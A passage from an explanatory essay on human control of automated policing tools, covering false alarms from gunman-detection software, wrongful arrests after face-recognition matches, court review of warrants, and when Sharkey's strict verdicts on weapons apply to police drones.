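Gunmen are also rare, so false alarms would outnumber real ones even more than civilian lorries outnumbered rocket launchers in the earlier example. Suppose the software watches 100 festivals of 10,000 people each, finds the one real gunman and wrongly flags one person in every 10,000. Then 100 of its 101 alarms would be wrong. An officer at level 4 who stopped nine out of ten false alarms would still let the drone shock ten innocent people. The alarms would do far less harm if they only turned a camera towards the person and alerted an officer.

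### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Hasty approval and missing context cause the same problems in policing as in military command. The face recognition cases add to Sharkey's account because most of the detectives, unlike operators facing an incoming missile, could have taken another day to check an alibi. They had no reason to doubt the name they had received, and no rule required them to look for one.

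Arrests differ from attacks mainly in that police can release someone they have wrongly arrested. This makes level 3 easier to accept for arrests, provided that police must find independent evidence. But release can come late and may undo little of the harm. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a false match, and Kimberlee Williams lost her job. The arrest itself can also be dangerous, because the officers are armed and may believe they are facing a violent criminal.

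Courts can also review an arrest, whereas nobody outside the army usually reviews a strike before it happens. The quality of a court's review depends on the information it receives. Maryland police did not tell the court that Kimberlee Williams's name had come from face recognition, according to Yu and Wessler. Detroit addresses this problem by requiring the match report to accompany any warrant request, a rule other police forces could easily copy.

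Most police tools apply no force. Sharkey's verdicts would be far too strict for a drone that flies itself to a car crash and films it. Such a drone raises questions about privacy more than about control of weapons. The verdicts become relevant when a machine's output singles out a person for the police to stop, arrest or shoot. They apply most fully to a drone that fires, even with a weapon meant not to kill, because no court can undo the injury.
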